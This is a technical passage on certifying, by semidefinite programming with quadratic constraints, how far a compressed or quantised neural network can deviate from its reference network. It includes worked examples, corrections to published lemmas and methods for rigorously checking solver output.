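| Property | ReLU | Leaky ReLU | ELU | tanh | Sigmoid − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
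| Slope and sector limits | 0 and 1 | a and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.25 |
| Lower limit of output | 0 | none | −a | −1 | −0.5 |
| Upper limit of output | none | none | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| φ(s) ≥ 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| φ(s) ≥ s | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| φ(s)(φ(s) − s) = 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |

Published tables differ from this one in a few places. Fazlyab et al. give ELU a slope between 0 and 1 for every positive a, but just below zero its slope is close to a, so a = 2 requires an upper limit of 2. Li et al. and Drummond et al. mark φ(s) ≥ s as false for ELU, although it holds for a ≤ 1 because eˢ − 1 ≥ s. This mistake is harmless because it only removes a true constraint. For the sigmoid, Fazlyab et al. use an upper slope of 1, which is valid but four times steeper than necessary, as Pauli, Koch et al. noted in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*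 (2020).

The SDP can represent leaky ReLU as precisely as ReLU, because leaky ReLU is φ(s) = as + (1 − a)ReLU(s), a scaled ReLU plus a linear term. The complementarity constraint, written in terms of φ, becomes (φ(s) − as)(φ(s) − s) = 0.

GELU and SiLU, which are common in newer networks, need more care because they decrease over part of their domain. SiLU(s) is s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and GELU(s) is s times the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. As s rises from −3 to −1, SiLU falls from −0.142 to −0.269, and the expression in the slope restriction with limits 0 and 1, which should be non-negative, equals −0.27. Fazlyab and colleagues describe all commonly used activation functions as gradients of convex functions, but such gradients never decrease, so the description doesn't fit GELU or SiLU.

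The slope restriction works again with wider limits: −0.1 and 1.1 for SiLU, and −0.13 and 1.13 for GELU. The sector constraint with 0 and 1 needs no change, because φ(s)/s is a number between 0 and 1 for both functions. Positivity, positive complement and complementarity all fail. In place of the first two we can use

φ(s) + c ≥ 0 and φ(s) − s + c ≥ 0

with c = 0.279 for SiLU and 0.171 for GELU. The same c works in both inequalities because φ(s) − s = φ(−s). Products of these shifted quantities then replace the ReLU cross products. No equality replaces complementarity, so the description is looser than for ReLU.

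All of these constraints hold for every s. If a quick calculation shows that s stays within a narrower range on the input set, we can use tighter constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues use the equation φ(s) = s for a ReLU neuron that is always on, and φ(s) = 0 for one that is always off. For tanh with s between −2 and 2, the lower edge of the sector rises from 0 to tanh(2)/2, or about 0.48.

### Coupling constraints

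A coupling constraint links a neuron of the reference network with a neuron of the compressed one. Let s and t be the values that enter the two activation functions, and write d = s − t for their difference and e = φ(s) − φ(t) for the difference in the outputs. When the slope is between 0 and 1, the inequality from the one-neuron proof takes the general form

e(d − e) ≥ 0

so e lies between 0 and d.

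The coupling constraint matters even for two identical neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. Here d = 0, so the constraint becomes −e² ≥ 0 and correctly forces the error to be zero. Without it, an SDP that contains the box and every ReLU constraint on each single neuron cannot prove a bound smaller than 1, which is the full width of the neuron's output range.

To see why, take two impossible combinations, (x, a, b) = (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). At both, (a − b)² is 1, while the box constraint and both complementarity terms are zero. The remaining terms are linear, and the second combination is the first with every sign reversed, so their sums at the two combinations are negatives of each other. The sum is therefore non-negative at one of the combinations, where the S-procedure inequality requires 1 − γ plus that sum to be at most zero. So γ is at least 1, whatever the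 multipliers are.

In deeper layers the coupling constraints work together with the weights. If one layer's outputs are a in the reference network and b in the compressed one, and its outgoing weights are W and W′, the difference that enters the next layer is

d = W(a − b) + (W − W′)b

plus any difference in the biases. Take a = ReLU(0.8x) and b = ReLU(0.75x), and let compression change the next weight from 0.6 to 0.5. The error a − b is at most 0.05 and b is at most 0.75, so d is at most 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.105. The next coupling constraint then limits the error after the next activation function to the same 0.105.

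Li and colleagues allow a coupling constraint between any two neurons, not just counterparts. If two networks have 40 neurons each, there are 40 pairs of counterparts and 1,600 pairs with one neuron from each network. If pruning removes a neuron, its counterpart can still share constraints with the neurons that remain.

The coupling constraint above is no longer valid if the two networks use different activation functions, as happens when cheap hardware replaces tanh with a straight line clamped between −1 and 1. These two functions never differ by more than 0.239, so an engineer can write the compressed neuron's output as tanh(t) + r, keep the coupling constraint for the tanh part and add the constraint 0.239² − r² ≥ 0 on r.

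### An invalid constraint in LipSDP

Coupling several neurons at once once led to a false theorem. LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is an SDP that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a single network. It compares two runs of that network on different inputs. For neuron i, let dᵢ be the difference between the values entering it in the two runs, and eᵢ the difference between its outputs. The constraint eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≥ 0 is true for the reason given above. The paper's first lemma also claimed that, for any two neurons i and j,

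(eᵢ − eⱼ)((dᵢ − dⱼ) − (eᵢ − eⱼ)) ≥ 0

This would be correct if eᵢ were the same slope-restricted function of dᵢ for every neuron, but eᵢ also depends on the neuron's starting input. For example, raising the input of a ReLU neuron by 1 raises its output by 1 if the neuron was already on, but may change nothing if it was off.

Pauli and colleagues found a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0, so d₁ = 1.5 and e₁ = 0. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1, so d₂ = 1 and e₂ = 1. The left side is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (Their matrix expression is twice as large and should come to −3. The paper prints −2, but the sign is what disproves the lemma.)

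Their other example shows how badly the bound can fail. The network

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

stays within 0.0843 of the cosine for x between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Its two hidden neurons have the same input weight, which makes d₁ and d₂ equal for every pair of inputs. The false constraint then becomes −(e₁ − e₂)² ≥ 0 and forces e₁ = e₂. Since the output changes by the difference between e₁ and e₂, LipSDP certifies a Lipschitz constant as close to zero as one likes, as if the network's output never changed.

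Pauli and colleagues keep only the multipliers that belong to single neurons, and the theorem holds with this restriction. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP without multipliers between different layers. However, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) refers to the original lemma for its set of multipliers, so anyone implementing LipSDP from the review should use a diagonal multiplier matrix instead.

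The pairwise constraints of DeepSDP look almost the same but are valid. They compare the values of two neurons, φ(sᵢ) and φ(sⱼ), for a single network input, as does the ReLU version in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019). The pairs (sᵢ, φ(sᵢ)) and (sⱼ, φ(sⱼ)) are two points on the graph of φ, and the slope restriction applies to any two such points. The constraints of Li and colleagues also use individual neuron values, so they avoid the fault even when the neurons belong to different networks or layers.

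The fault could return if someone tried to shrink the SDP by keeping only the differences d and e between the two networks. In that formulation, each neuron may share a slope restriction with its counterpart, but the differences of two neurons may not appear together in LipSDP's way. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a valid replacement for ReLU:

(d₁ − d₂)² + 2e₁e₂ ≥ 0

Each e lies between 0 and its own d. If d₁ and d₂ have the same sign, e₁e₂ is not negative. If they have opposite signs, e₁e₂ is at least d₁d₂, and the left side is at least d₁² + d₂². The proof uses only the fact that each e lies between 0 and its d, so the constraint holds whether the two runs come from one network or from a reference network and its compressed version. Vahedi Noori and colleagues first guessed that constraints on single neurons were the complete set of constraints on differences, but abandoned the guess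 after finding small networks for which those constraints gave needlessly large Lipschitz bounds.

### Rounded inputs

Rounded weights and biases are known numbers, but a rounded input varies with x and needs constraints of its own. For rounding toward zero, Li and colleagues use the sector constraint

(s − q(s))q(s) ≥ 0

which holds because q(s) lies between 0 and s. It fails for the other two rounding modes. With Δ = 0.25, rounding 0.2 to the nearest step gives 0.25, and the left side is (−0.05)(0.25) = −0.0125. Floor sends −0.1 to −0.25, which gives (0.15)(−0.25) = −0.0375.

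Rounding to the nearest step satisfies the constraint for a wider sector, q(s)(2s − q(s)) ≥ 0. The result q(s) is zero when |s| is below Δ/2, and otherwise its magnitude exceeds |s| by at most Δ/2, so q(s) always lies between 0 and 2s. No sector contains floor, which, when Δ = 0.25, rounds −0.001 and any negative number closer to zero to −0.25.

The size of the rounding error gives a constraint for every mode:

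| Rounding mode | Range of s − q(s) | Constraint on the error | Valid sector constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward zero | −Δ to Δ | Δ² − (s − q(s))² ≥ 0 | (s − q(s))q(s) ≥ 0 |
| Nearest | −Δ/2 to Δ/2 | Δ²/4 − (s − q(s))² ≥ 0 | (2s − q(s))q(s) ≥ 0 |
| Floor | 0 to Δ | (s − q(s))(Δ − s + q(s)) ≥ 0 | none |

Because of the mismatch between floor and truncation in Li and colleagues' paper, an SDP that includes their sector constraint can produce a false certificate if the device applies floor to signed inputs. The constraint Δ² − (s − q(s))² ≥ 0 holds in all three modes and for stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighbouring steps at random. An engineer who isn't sure how the hardware rounds can use this constraint alone and accept a looser bound.

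In their table of function properties, Li and colleagues also mark the quantiser as slope-restricted, but a step function is not. When the input rises by 0.01, from 0.24 to 0.25, the output jumps from 0 to 0.25. Slope restriction with limits 0 and 1 requires a non-negative product, but here the product is 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.25) = −0.06. Their lemma on the quantiser doesn't use this property, so the entry does not affect their theorem, but it would mislead someone who added constraints from the table. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers in any of the three modes, so the weaker property (q(s) − q(t))(s − t) ≥ 0 does hold.

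### Rounded and clamped hidden values

Li and colleagues say that their analysis could include the rounding of hidden values if the quantised activation functions satisfy the quadratic constraints. A rounded ReLU does not satisfy the constraints of an ordinary one. With Δ = 0.25 and rounding toward zero, an input of 0.3 gives an output of 0.25. This violates positive complement because the output is less than the input, and it violates complementarity because 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.3) is −0.0125 instead of zero.

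The solution is to treat the rounding error as a separate unknown r and write the compressed neuron's output as h = ReLU(t) + r. The ReLU part keeps all its constraints, including the coupling to the reference network, and r satisfies the error constraint for the hardware's rounding mode. For rounding to the nearest step, this constraint is Δ²/4 − r² ≥ 0, where Δ is now the step size of the hidden format. The SDP gains one unknown for each hidden neuron. It also allows the most harmful combination of rounding errors across the network, although the actual errors depend on one another.

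Clamping needs a further change. When a hidden format that ends at H = 3.75 clamps the value 5, as in the earlier example, two neurons with the same input have d = 0 but e = 1.25, and the ordinary coupling constraint would require −1.25² ≥ 0. But a clamped ReLU equals the difference of two ordinary ones:

clamp(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − H)

Clamping t to the range from 0 to H gives ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − H). Both terms are zero when t is below 0, only the first is active when t is between 0 and H, and their difference is H when t is above H. For example, with H = 3.75 and t = 5, the terms are 5 and 1.25, and their difference is 3.75. The SDP can therefore replace each clamped neuron with two ReLU neurons and apply every ReLU constraint to both. Rounding before or after clamping gives the same result because 0 and H are values the number format can represent.

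If a range calculation shows that t never exceeds H on the input set, the second ReLU is always zero and can be left out.

### Feed-forward, recurrent and equilibrium networks

None of these constraints depends on how the neurons are connected. The connections enter the SDP separately, through a compact form that Drummond and colleagues use. They put the outputs of all hidden neurons into one list x̌ and write

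x̌ = φ(Wx̌ + W₀x + b)

with the network's output equal to a matrix times x̌ plus a bias. Different architectures correspond to different patterns in W.

For a feed-forward network with two hidden layers, the only non-zero block of W contains the weights from the first layer to the second. Skip connections, which bypass one or more layers, add non-zero blocks elsewhere below the diagonal. W can therefore also represent residual networks, where a layer adds its result to its own input, because the next layer applies its weights to both parts of the sum.

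A recurrent network feeds its neurons' outputs back as inputs at the next time step. Over a fixed number of steps, it is a feed-forward network with the same weights at each step, so 20 neurons over 50 steps become 1,000 entries in x̌. For an unlimited number of steps, Vahedi Noori and colleagues combine ReLU constraints with a stability argument from control theory to bound the gain, which is the ratio of the total size of the outputs to that of the inputs. They apply this to one network at a time, but a reference network and its compressed version, running side by side on the same inputs, form one larger recurrent network whose output is the difference between their outputs. The same theorem should therefore bound the compression error, at least for networks without biases, since the theorem doesn't include biases.

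In an equilibrium network, W can connect any neuron to any other, and x̌ is any solution of the equation. A solution may not exist or may not be unique. For example, x̌ = ReLU(2x̌ + x) has two solutions, 0 and 1, when x = −1, and none when x = 1. The quadratic constraints hold for every solution that exists, so an error bound covers all of them, but the bound is vacuous for inputs with no solution. An engineer has to establish separately that both networks have a solution for every input in the input set.

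A convolution, the basic operation of image networks, slides a small filter over the image. It is linear, so it enters the SDP as a large matrix with mostly zero entries. A 3 × 3 filter on an image of 28 × 28 pixels gives 26 × 26 = 676 outputs, each depending on nine pixels, so about 6,000 of the matrix's 530,000 entries are non-zero. Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, is also linear. So is batch normalisation once training has ended, because its means and scales are then fixed.

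### Comparing a network with model predictive control

The reference model doesn't have to be a neural network. It can be a model predictive controller, which chooses a machine's next action by solving an optimisation problem at each time step. The controller predicts the effect of several future actions, picks the sequence that minimises its objective, carries out the first action and then starts again. Because this takes time, engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate the controller. Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, bound the worst-case difference between the controller and the network.

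They consider a linear system in state x. The controller chooses the sequence of actions z that minimises zᵀHz + zᵀhx, where H and h are fixed matrices, subject to limits Lz ≤ b with b ≥ 0. They need a quadratic constraint that the optimal z always satisfies, and obtain

−(zᵀHz + zᵀhx) ≥ 0

The proof is again short. Doing nothing, z = 0, is within the limits and costs zero, so the optimal sequence can't cost more than zero. (A stronger version with 2zᵀHz in place of zᵀHz also holds, because the cost cannot fall as one moves from the optimum toward z = 0.)

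The limits make each entry of b − Lz non-negative. The output of each ReLU neuron in the network is also non-negative, so the product of any such entry and any such output is non-negative. These products couple the two control actions and have the same form as the cross products between two ReLU networks. The resulting SDP bounds the squared difference between the control actions by γₓ‖x‖² + γ for every state in a box.

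Drummond and colleagues tested the method on a system with two state variables, a horizon of ten steps and actions between −0.1 and 0.1. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 neurons, ten networks of each size, to imitate the controller. The SDP returned γ = 0 for every network, so the two controllers agree exactly at x = 0, where the system should come to rest. The bound on γₓ was always above the largest value found by sampling. The gap was fairly small for the small networks but grew with the number of neurons. The paper also gives an SDP for the reverse task of designing a predictive controller that approximates a given network, but its numerical examples don't include it.

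### Functions that need other constraints

Some common components, such as max-pooling, act on several values at once, unlike activation functions applied to single numbers. Max-pooling outputs the largest of a group of values, and ReLU constraints can describe it because max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v). Taking the maximum of four values uses this identity three times, which adds three neurons.

GroupSort sorts the values within each group, so each output depends on several inputs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) describes it using the facts that sorting never increases the distance between two lists and leaves their sums unchanged. If d and e now denote the lists of input and output differences, the constraints are ‖d‖² − ‖e‖² ≥ 0 and (sum of d − sum of e)² = 0. Because these constraints concern differences, they can directly couple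 a reference network with its compressed version.

Binarised networks often use the sign activation, which outputs −1 or 1. It satisfies φ(s)² = 1 and sφ(s) ≥ 0, but the output change e has no limit in terms of the input change d. If compression changes a neuron's input from 0.001 to −0.001, its output changes by 2. This jump is real, so better constraints on that neuron could not rule it out. A small bound is possible only if one can show that the neuron's input stays away from zero or that later layers suppress the change.

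The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Treated as a function of the whole list, it has slopes between 0 and 1, and the LipSDP paper gives the constraint eᵀ(d − e) ≥ 0. This constraint is enough for a softmax at the end of a classifier. Attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text or image, are harder to describe because they compute each score as a product of two lists that both depend on the input, and then multiply the softmax outputs by a third such list.

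The SDP can still include a product of two unknowns if the result is treated as a new unknown. For a score z computed from lists k and m, the equation z − kᵀm = 0 is a quadratic constraint. An attention layer on 128 words has 128² = 16,384 scores for each of its parallel parts, or heads, so the SDP quickly becomes very large. Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, needs the same treatment. If the standard deviation σ > 0 is a new unknown, the equations yσ = x − mean for each output y and σ² = variance are both quadratic constraints.

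Li and colleagues say that their method applies to many network structures and activation functions. This is mathematically right, but they tested it only on feed-forward ReLU networks.

| Component | How quadratic constraints cover it | Tested by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward ReLU network | directly | yes, up to four hidden layers of ten neurons |
| Inputs rounded toward zero | sector and error constraints | yes |
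| Leaky ReLU, ELU, tanh, sigmoid | directly | no |
| GELU, SiLU | wider slope limits and shifted inequalities | no |
| Rounded and clamped hidden values | one more unknown and one more ReLU per neuron | no |
| Skip connections, recurrent and equilibrium networks | through the pattern of W | no |
| Convolutions, average pooling | as matrices with mostly zero entries | no |
| Max-pooling | additional ReLU neurons | no |
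| GroupSort | constraints on distances and sums | no |
| Sign activations | only weakly, with no limit on e | no |
| Attention, layer normalisation | equations for products of unknowns | no |

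## Building, solving and checking the semi-definite program

After listing the true quadratic constraints, we need to find a multiplier for each one. The single neuron in the first section needed only two, but a pair of networks with 40 neurons each can have thousands, so we need a computer to write down the inequality and search for the multipliers. A wrong sign or a stray factor of two can produce a false bound, and the solver's answer is only approximate, so the result needs a separate check.

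### Assembling the matrix

Li and colleagues first put everything that varies with the input into one vector:

η = (x₁, x₂, a, b, 1)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs of the reference and compressed networks, and a and b contain the outputs of all their hidden neurons. The 1 at the end allows a quadratic expression in η to include linear and constant terms. With n inputs and N hidden neurons per network, η has 2n + 2N + 1 entries. The largest networks in the experiments had one input and four layers of ten neurons, which gives 83 entries. If both networks receive the same input, x₂ can be omitted from η.

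Each constraint then becomes a symmetric matrix. For an input between l and u, the box constraint expands to

(x − l)(u − x) = −x² + (l + u)x − lu ≥ 0

and its matrix is

| | x | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | −1 | (l + u)/2 |
| **1** | (l + u)/2 | −lu |

The coefficient of x² goes on the diagonal. The coefficient of a product of two different entries, here x and 1, is split equally between two positions mirrored across the diagonal, because the matrix expression adds both. Fazlyab and colleagues print the same matrix with every entry doubled, which makes no difference because halving the multiplier cancels the doubling.

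The constraints on activation functions also involve s and t, the values that enter the neurons of the two networks. These are not in η, but each of them is a weighted sum of entries of η, with the bias multiplying the final 1. So there is a matrix E of known numbers for which

(s, t, a, b, 1) = Eη

If the matrix Λ represents the activation constraints in terms of the vector on the left, EᵀΛE represents them in terms of η. (Li and colleagues print the relation with E multiplying that vector instead of η, but their later formulas need the version above.) The rounded or pruned weights enter the SDP through E and the output layer.

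The last ingredient is the error matrix G. The outputs of both networks are linear in η, so their squared difference is quadratic in η, and G is the matrix for which

ηᵀGη = ‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖² − γ − γ₁‖x₁‖² − γ₂‖x₂‖² − γₓ‖x₁ − x₂‖²

Proving the error bound means proving that this expression is never positive on the input set. Let P be the sum of the input-set matrices, each times its multiplier, and let Q be the same for the rounding of the inputs. The SDP is

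minimise w₀γ + w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + wₓγₓ

subject to P + Q + EᵀΛE + G ≺ 0

with all four γ terms non-negative, along with the multipliers of all inequalities. The symbol ≺ 0 means that every eigenvalue is negative. If the compressed network receives exact inputs, Q drops out.

The user chooses the weights w, which set the relative importance of the four terms. One choice comes from the conversion formula in the section on stating the bound, error² ≤ γ + (γ₁ + γ₂)B + γₓD, where B is the largest possible ‖x₁‖² and D is the sum of the squared largest rounding gaps. With w₀ = 1, w₁ = w₂ = B and wₓ = D, the SDP minimises the square of the converted bound. For one input between −1 and 1, truncated with a step size of 0.25, B is 1 and D is 0.0625. Setting all four weights to 1 would then give γₓ sixteen times the weight it has in the squared bound.

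### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Li and colleagues is short. Suppose that the two networks, the input set and the input rounding satisfy the quadratic constraints in P, Q and Λ. If some choice of multipliers and γ terms satisfies the matrix condition, then

‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x₁‖² + γ₂‖x₂‖² + γₓ‖x₁ − x₂‖²

for every permitted pair of inputs.

To prove it, take any permitted pair, run both networks, and put the resulting values into η. Multiply the matrix condition by ηᵀ on the left and η on the right. Since η ends in 1 it is not the zero vector, so

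ηᵀPη + ηᵀQη + ηᵀEᵀΛEη + ηᵀGη < 0

The first three terms are sums of true constraints times valid multipliers, so none is negative. The last term must therefore be negative, which gives the bound.

The proof also works with ⪯ in place of ≺, since ηᵀGη ≤ 0 is enough. The strict inequality is useful in practice because it leaves some room for numerical error.

### Two neurons by hand

The smallest example in which errors can cancel has two hidden neurons:

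f₁(x) = ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(−0.8x)

f₂(x) = ReLU(0.75x) + ReLU(−0.75x)

with x between −1 and 1. The first function is 0.8|x| and the second is 0.75|x|, so the worst-case error is 0.05, at either end of the range.

The full vector is η = (x, a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, 1), but here the differences e₁ = a₁ − b₁ and e₂ = a₂ − b₂ are enough. Write u = 0.05x. The values entering the first pair of neurons differ by u, and those entering the second pair differ by −u. The slope restriction gives one coupling constraint for each pair:

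e₁(u − e₁) ≥ 0 and e₂(−u − e₂) ≥ 0

The error in the output is e₁ + e₂. Giving both constraints a multiplier of 2 leads to

(e₁ + e₂)² + 2e₁(u − e₁) + 2e₂(−u − e₂) = u² − (e₁ − e₂ − u)² ≤ u² ≤ 0.0025

so the error is at most 0.05, which is the true worst case. In the notation of the theorem, γ₁ is 0.0025 and the other terms are zero, or γ is 0.0025 if we want a single number.

For the single number, the box constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 also gets a multiplier, 0.0025. The row and column that belong to the constant 1 are then zero, and the rest of the matrix is

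| | e₁ | e₂ | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e₁** | −1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| **e₂** | 1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| **x** | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.0025 |

Its eigenvalues are −2.0025, 0 and 0. The zeros are typical of a best possible bound, because we could lower γ a little if every eigenvalue were negative.

A simpler bound multiplies the 2-norm of the change in the first-layer weights by the 2-norm of the output weights. The changes are 0.05 and −0.05, with a 2-norm of 0.0707, and the output weights are 1 and 1, with a 2-norm of 1.414. The product is 0.1, twice the true error, because the bound allows both neurons to be off by 0.05 in the same direction. The coupling constraints rule this out because the first keeps e₁ between 0 and u and the second keeps e₂ between 0 and −u, so the errors never have the same sign.

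Without coupling, the SDP can do much worse than the simple product. Take the single neuron a = ReLU(0.8x) and its compressed version b = ReLU(0.75x), for which the SDP with coupling gives 0.05. Keep only the box and the constraints on each neuron separately. The best certificate is then

(a − b)² + 2a(0.8x − a) + (32/15)b(0.75x − b) = 0.64x² − (a + b − 0.8x)² − (2/15)b² ≤ 0.64

so the bound is 0.8, sixteen times too large. No other multipliers improve on it, for the same reason as with the two identical neurons in the previous section. The relaxation admits a = 0.8x with b = 0, so the reference neuron can be fully on while its compressed version is off. Anyone could get 0.8 without an SDP, by noting that a lies between 0 and 0.8 and b between 0 and 0.75.

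### A pruned neuron

For pruning, let the reference network be ReLU(0.8x) + 0.1·ReLU(−0.5x), and remove the second neuron because its output weight is small. The first neuron is the same in both networks and contributes no error. With p = ReLU(−0.5x), the remaining error is 0.1p, and a multiplier of 0.02 on the sector constraint p(−0.5x − p) ≥ 0 gives

(0.1p)² + 0.02p(−0.5x − p) = 0.0025x² − (0.1p + 0.05x)² ≤ 0.0025

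The error is at most 0.05, which it reaches at x = −1.

This calculation used the fact that the first neuron is identical in both networks. Suppose a program instead gives it two entries in η, as the general recipe does, and links them only by the slope restriction. The inputs of the two copies are equal, so the constraint on their difference e is −e² ≥ 0. The output error is now e + 0.1p, and if λ is the multiplier of −e² ≥ 0, the best bound is

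0.05 · √(λ/(λ − 1))

This is 0.071 for λ = 2 and 0.0503 for λ = 101. It approaches 0.05 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the solver keeps increasing λ until it terminates or runs into rounding errors. If compression leaves a neuron exactly unchanged, it is better for both networks to share a single entry in η for that neuron. When both networks receive the same input, this applies to every first-layer neuron whose incoming weights and bias stay the same.

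SDPs with this kind of flaw are called degenerate, and they are common. In *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, Monniaux (2009) showed that a standard way of proving polynomial inequalities by SDP generally produces degenerate problems that numerical methods have difficulty solving.

### Software

Li and colleagues wrote their SDP in MATLAB with YALMIP, a free toolbox that translates matrix inequalities into a solver's input format, and solved it with MOSEK, a commercial solver. They published their code and test models on GitHub.

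Open-source software is enough to do the same work. CVXPY in Python and JuMP in Julia can replace YALMIP, and SDPA, CSDP, Clarabel and SCS can solve the SDPs. Each step of SCS takes less computation, which helps with large problems, but SCS usually stops at a lower accuracy, so checking its output matters more.

Any solver should return the multipliers as well as the optimal value, because a reader who has only the optimal value must solve the problem again to check it.

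### Why the solver's answer is not yet a proof

In linear programming, the best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, and the simplex algorithm reaches it in a finite number of steps. The permitted region of an SDP is curved and generally has no finite list of corners to try. Roux, Iguernlala and Conchon (2018) explain in *A Non-linear Arithmetic Procedure for Control-Command Software Verification* that solvers therefore take steps that converge toward the optimum and stop when they are close enough. The result may slightly violate the matrix condition, because the best bound lies on the edge of the permitted region, where the largest eigenvalue is zero, and even a tiny error can push the solution outside.

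The violation is usually small, but solvers can be badly wrong without warning. In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil tested the solver SDPT3 on an SDP with a 3 × 3 matrix, whose exact solution they could work out by hand. For one setting of its two parameters, the optimal value was 9. SDPT3 returned two estimates, 8.9004 and 8.9990, and reported normal termination. When one parameter was changed from 0.0001 to −0.0001, the problem had no solution, but SDPT3 again reported normal termination, with optimal values of 28.2 and 142.9.

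In slides for *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, Roux (2022) gives an example from program verification. A loop replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁, starting anywhere within 1.5 of the origin. The aim is to find a polynomial that stays non-negative however often the loop runs. The optimisation returned

1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5×10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

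However, the claimed proof is false. If the loop starts at x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, a few multiplications show that both variables have a magnitude of about 1.59 after the third pass and that the polynomial is about −2.4.

### From approximate multipliers to a certificate

Fortunately, a bound can be rigorous even when the solver is not. The theorem accepts any valid multipliers, wherever they come from, so the solver only has to suggest some good ones. The check goes as follows:

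1. Take the multipliers and γ terms from the solver. Set to zero any that must be non-negative but came out slightly negative.
2. Rebuild the matrix M = P + Q + EᵀΛE + G from these numbers and the weights of the two networks.
3. Compute a number δ that is certainly at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of M.
4. If δ is zero or negative, the bound holds as it stands. Otherwise, compute a number R that ‖η‖² never exceeds on the input set, and replace γ by γ + δR.

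The last step works because ηᵀMη is at most δ‖η‖² for any vector η. In the proof of the theorem, the sum of the four terms is then at most δR instead of negative, and adding δR to γ compensates for this. Increasing γ changes only the bottom right entry of M, so M can still have a positive eigenvalue. The bound still holds because the values that occur in real networks are bounded.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the solver returns γ = 0.0025 and 1.99999999 instead of 2 for both coupling multipliers. M then has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸, in the direction where e₁ and e₂ are equal, so the matrix condition fails. On the input set, x² is at most 1 and each e² is at most 0.0025, which gives R = 1 + 1 + 0.005 = 2.005. The corrected γ is 0.00250002005, and the certified bound rises from 0.05 to 0.0500003, rounded upward. A violation of 10⁻⁴, which a less accurate solver might leave, would raise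 the certified bound to 0.052.

The correction can be larger than this. Suppose η contains 80 hidden values, each of which could be as large as 100. R is then about 800,000, and a violation of 10⁻⁸ adds 0.008 to the bound on the squared error, which raises an error bound of 0.05 to 0.10. Dividing each variable by its largest possible value before solving keeps R close to the number of entries in η.

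Jansson and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the correction is the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue times a size limit times the dimension of the matrix. Their result covers every matrix that the relaxation allows. A compression bound only needs to cover values the network can actually take, which form a single vector η, so the dimension drops out. *Termination and Verification for Ill-Posed Semidefinite Programming Problems* (Jansson, 2005) uses a similar limit on the size of solutions to obtain verified bounds even for ill-posed SDPs, which an arbitrarily small change in the data can make unsolvable. For a feed-forward network, a bounded input set gives such a limit because it also bounds every hidden value.

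Another way to absorb the violation is to solve the SDP with a safety margin. The eigenvalues of M must then lie below −ε, rather than just below zero, with ε somewhat larger than the expected numerical error. In the two-neuron example, coupling multipliers of 2.001, a box multiplier of 0.002502 and γ = 0.002503 put every eigenvalue below −7×10⁻⁷. The bound is 0.05003 and needs no estimate of R. If the check still fails, Jansson and colleagues increase the margin in proportion to the remaining violation and solve again.

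*Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (2022), a paper on how densely spheres can fill space, first minimises the objective to find the approximate optimum, then solves the problem again as a feasibility problem, where any valid solution will do. For a compression bound, an engineer could fix γ slightly above the first result and drop the objective. The solver then tends to stop well inside the permitted region rather than at its edge.

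### Computing the eigenvalue rigorously

Ordinary eigenvalue software also makes rounding errors, so it cannot supply δ on its own. Interval arithmetic solves this by replacing every number with a lower and an upper limit and rounding outward after each operation, so the exact result always lies between them. It should also be used in step 2, because building M involves many multiplications. The weights must be the ones the networks actually use. For instance, a reference weight of 0.8 stored in 32-bit floating point is about 0.800000012.

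Roux and colleagues describe a fast way to verify that M has no positive eigenvalue, or equivalently that −M has no negative one. A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it can be written as LᵀL for some matrix L. Cholesky decomposition is a standard algorithm that computes such an L and fails if none exists. To test −M, they subtract a small amount that covers all the rounding errors the algorithm could make, and run it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If it succeeds, M certainly has no positive eigenvalue. The work grows with the cube of the matrix size. For a matrix of 83 rows it is less than a million operations, a tiny fraction of what the solver needs.

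Their application is harder than the compression problem in one respect. To prove that a polynomial is a sum of squares, they need a matrix that satisfies a set of equations exactly, but the solver's matrix satisfies them only approximately. In the compression problem, the multipliers determine M completely, so there are no such equations to satisfy.

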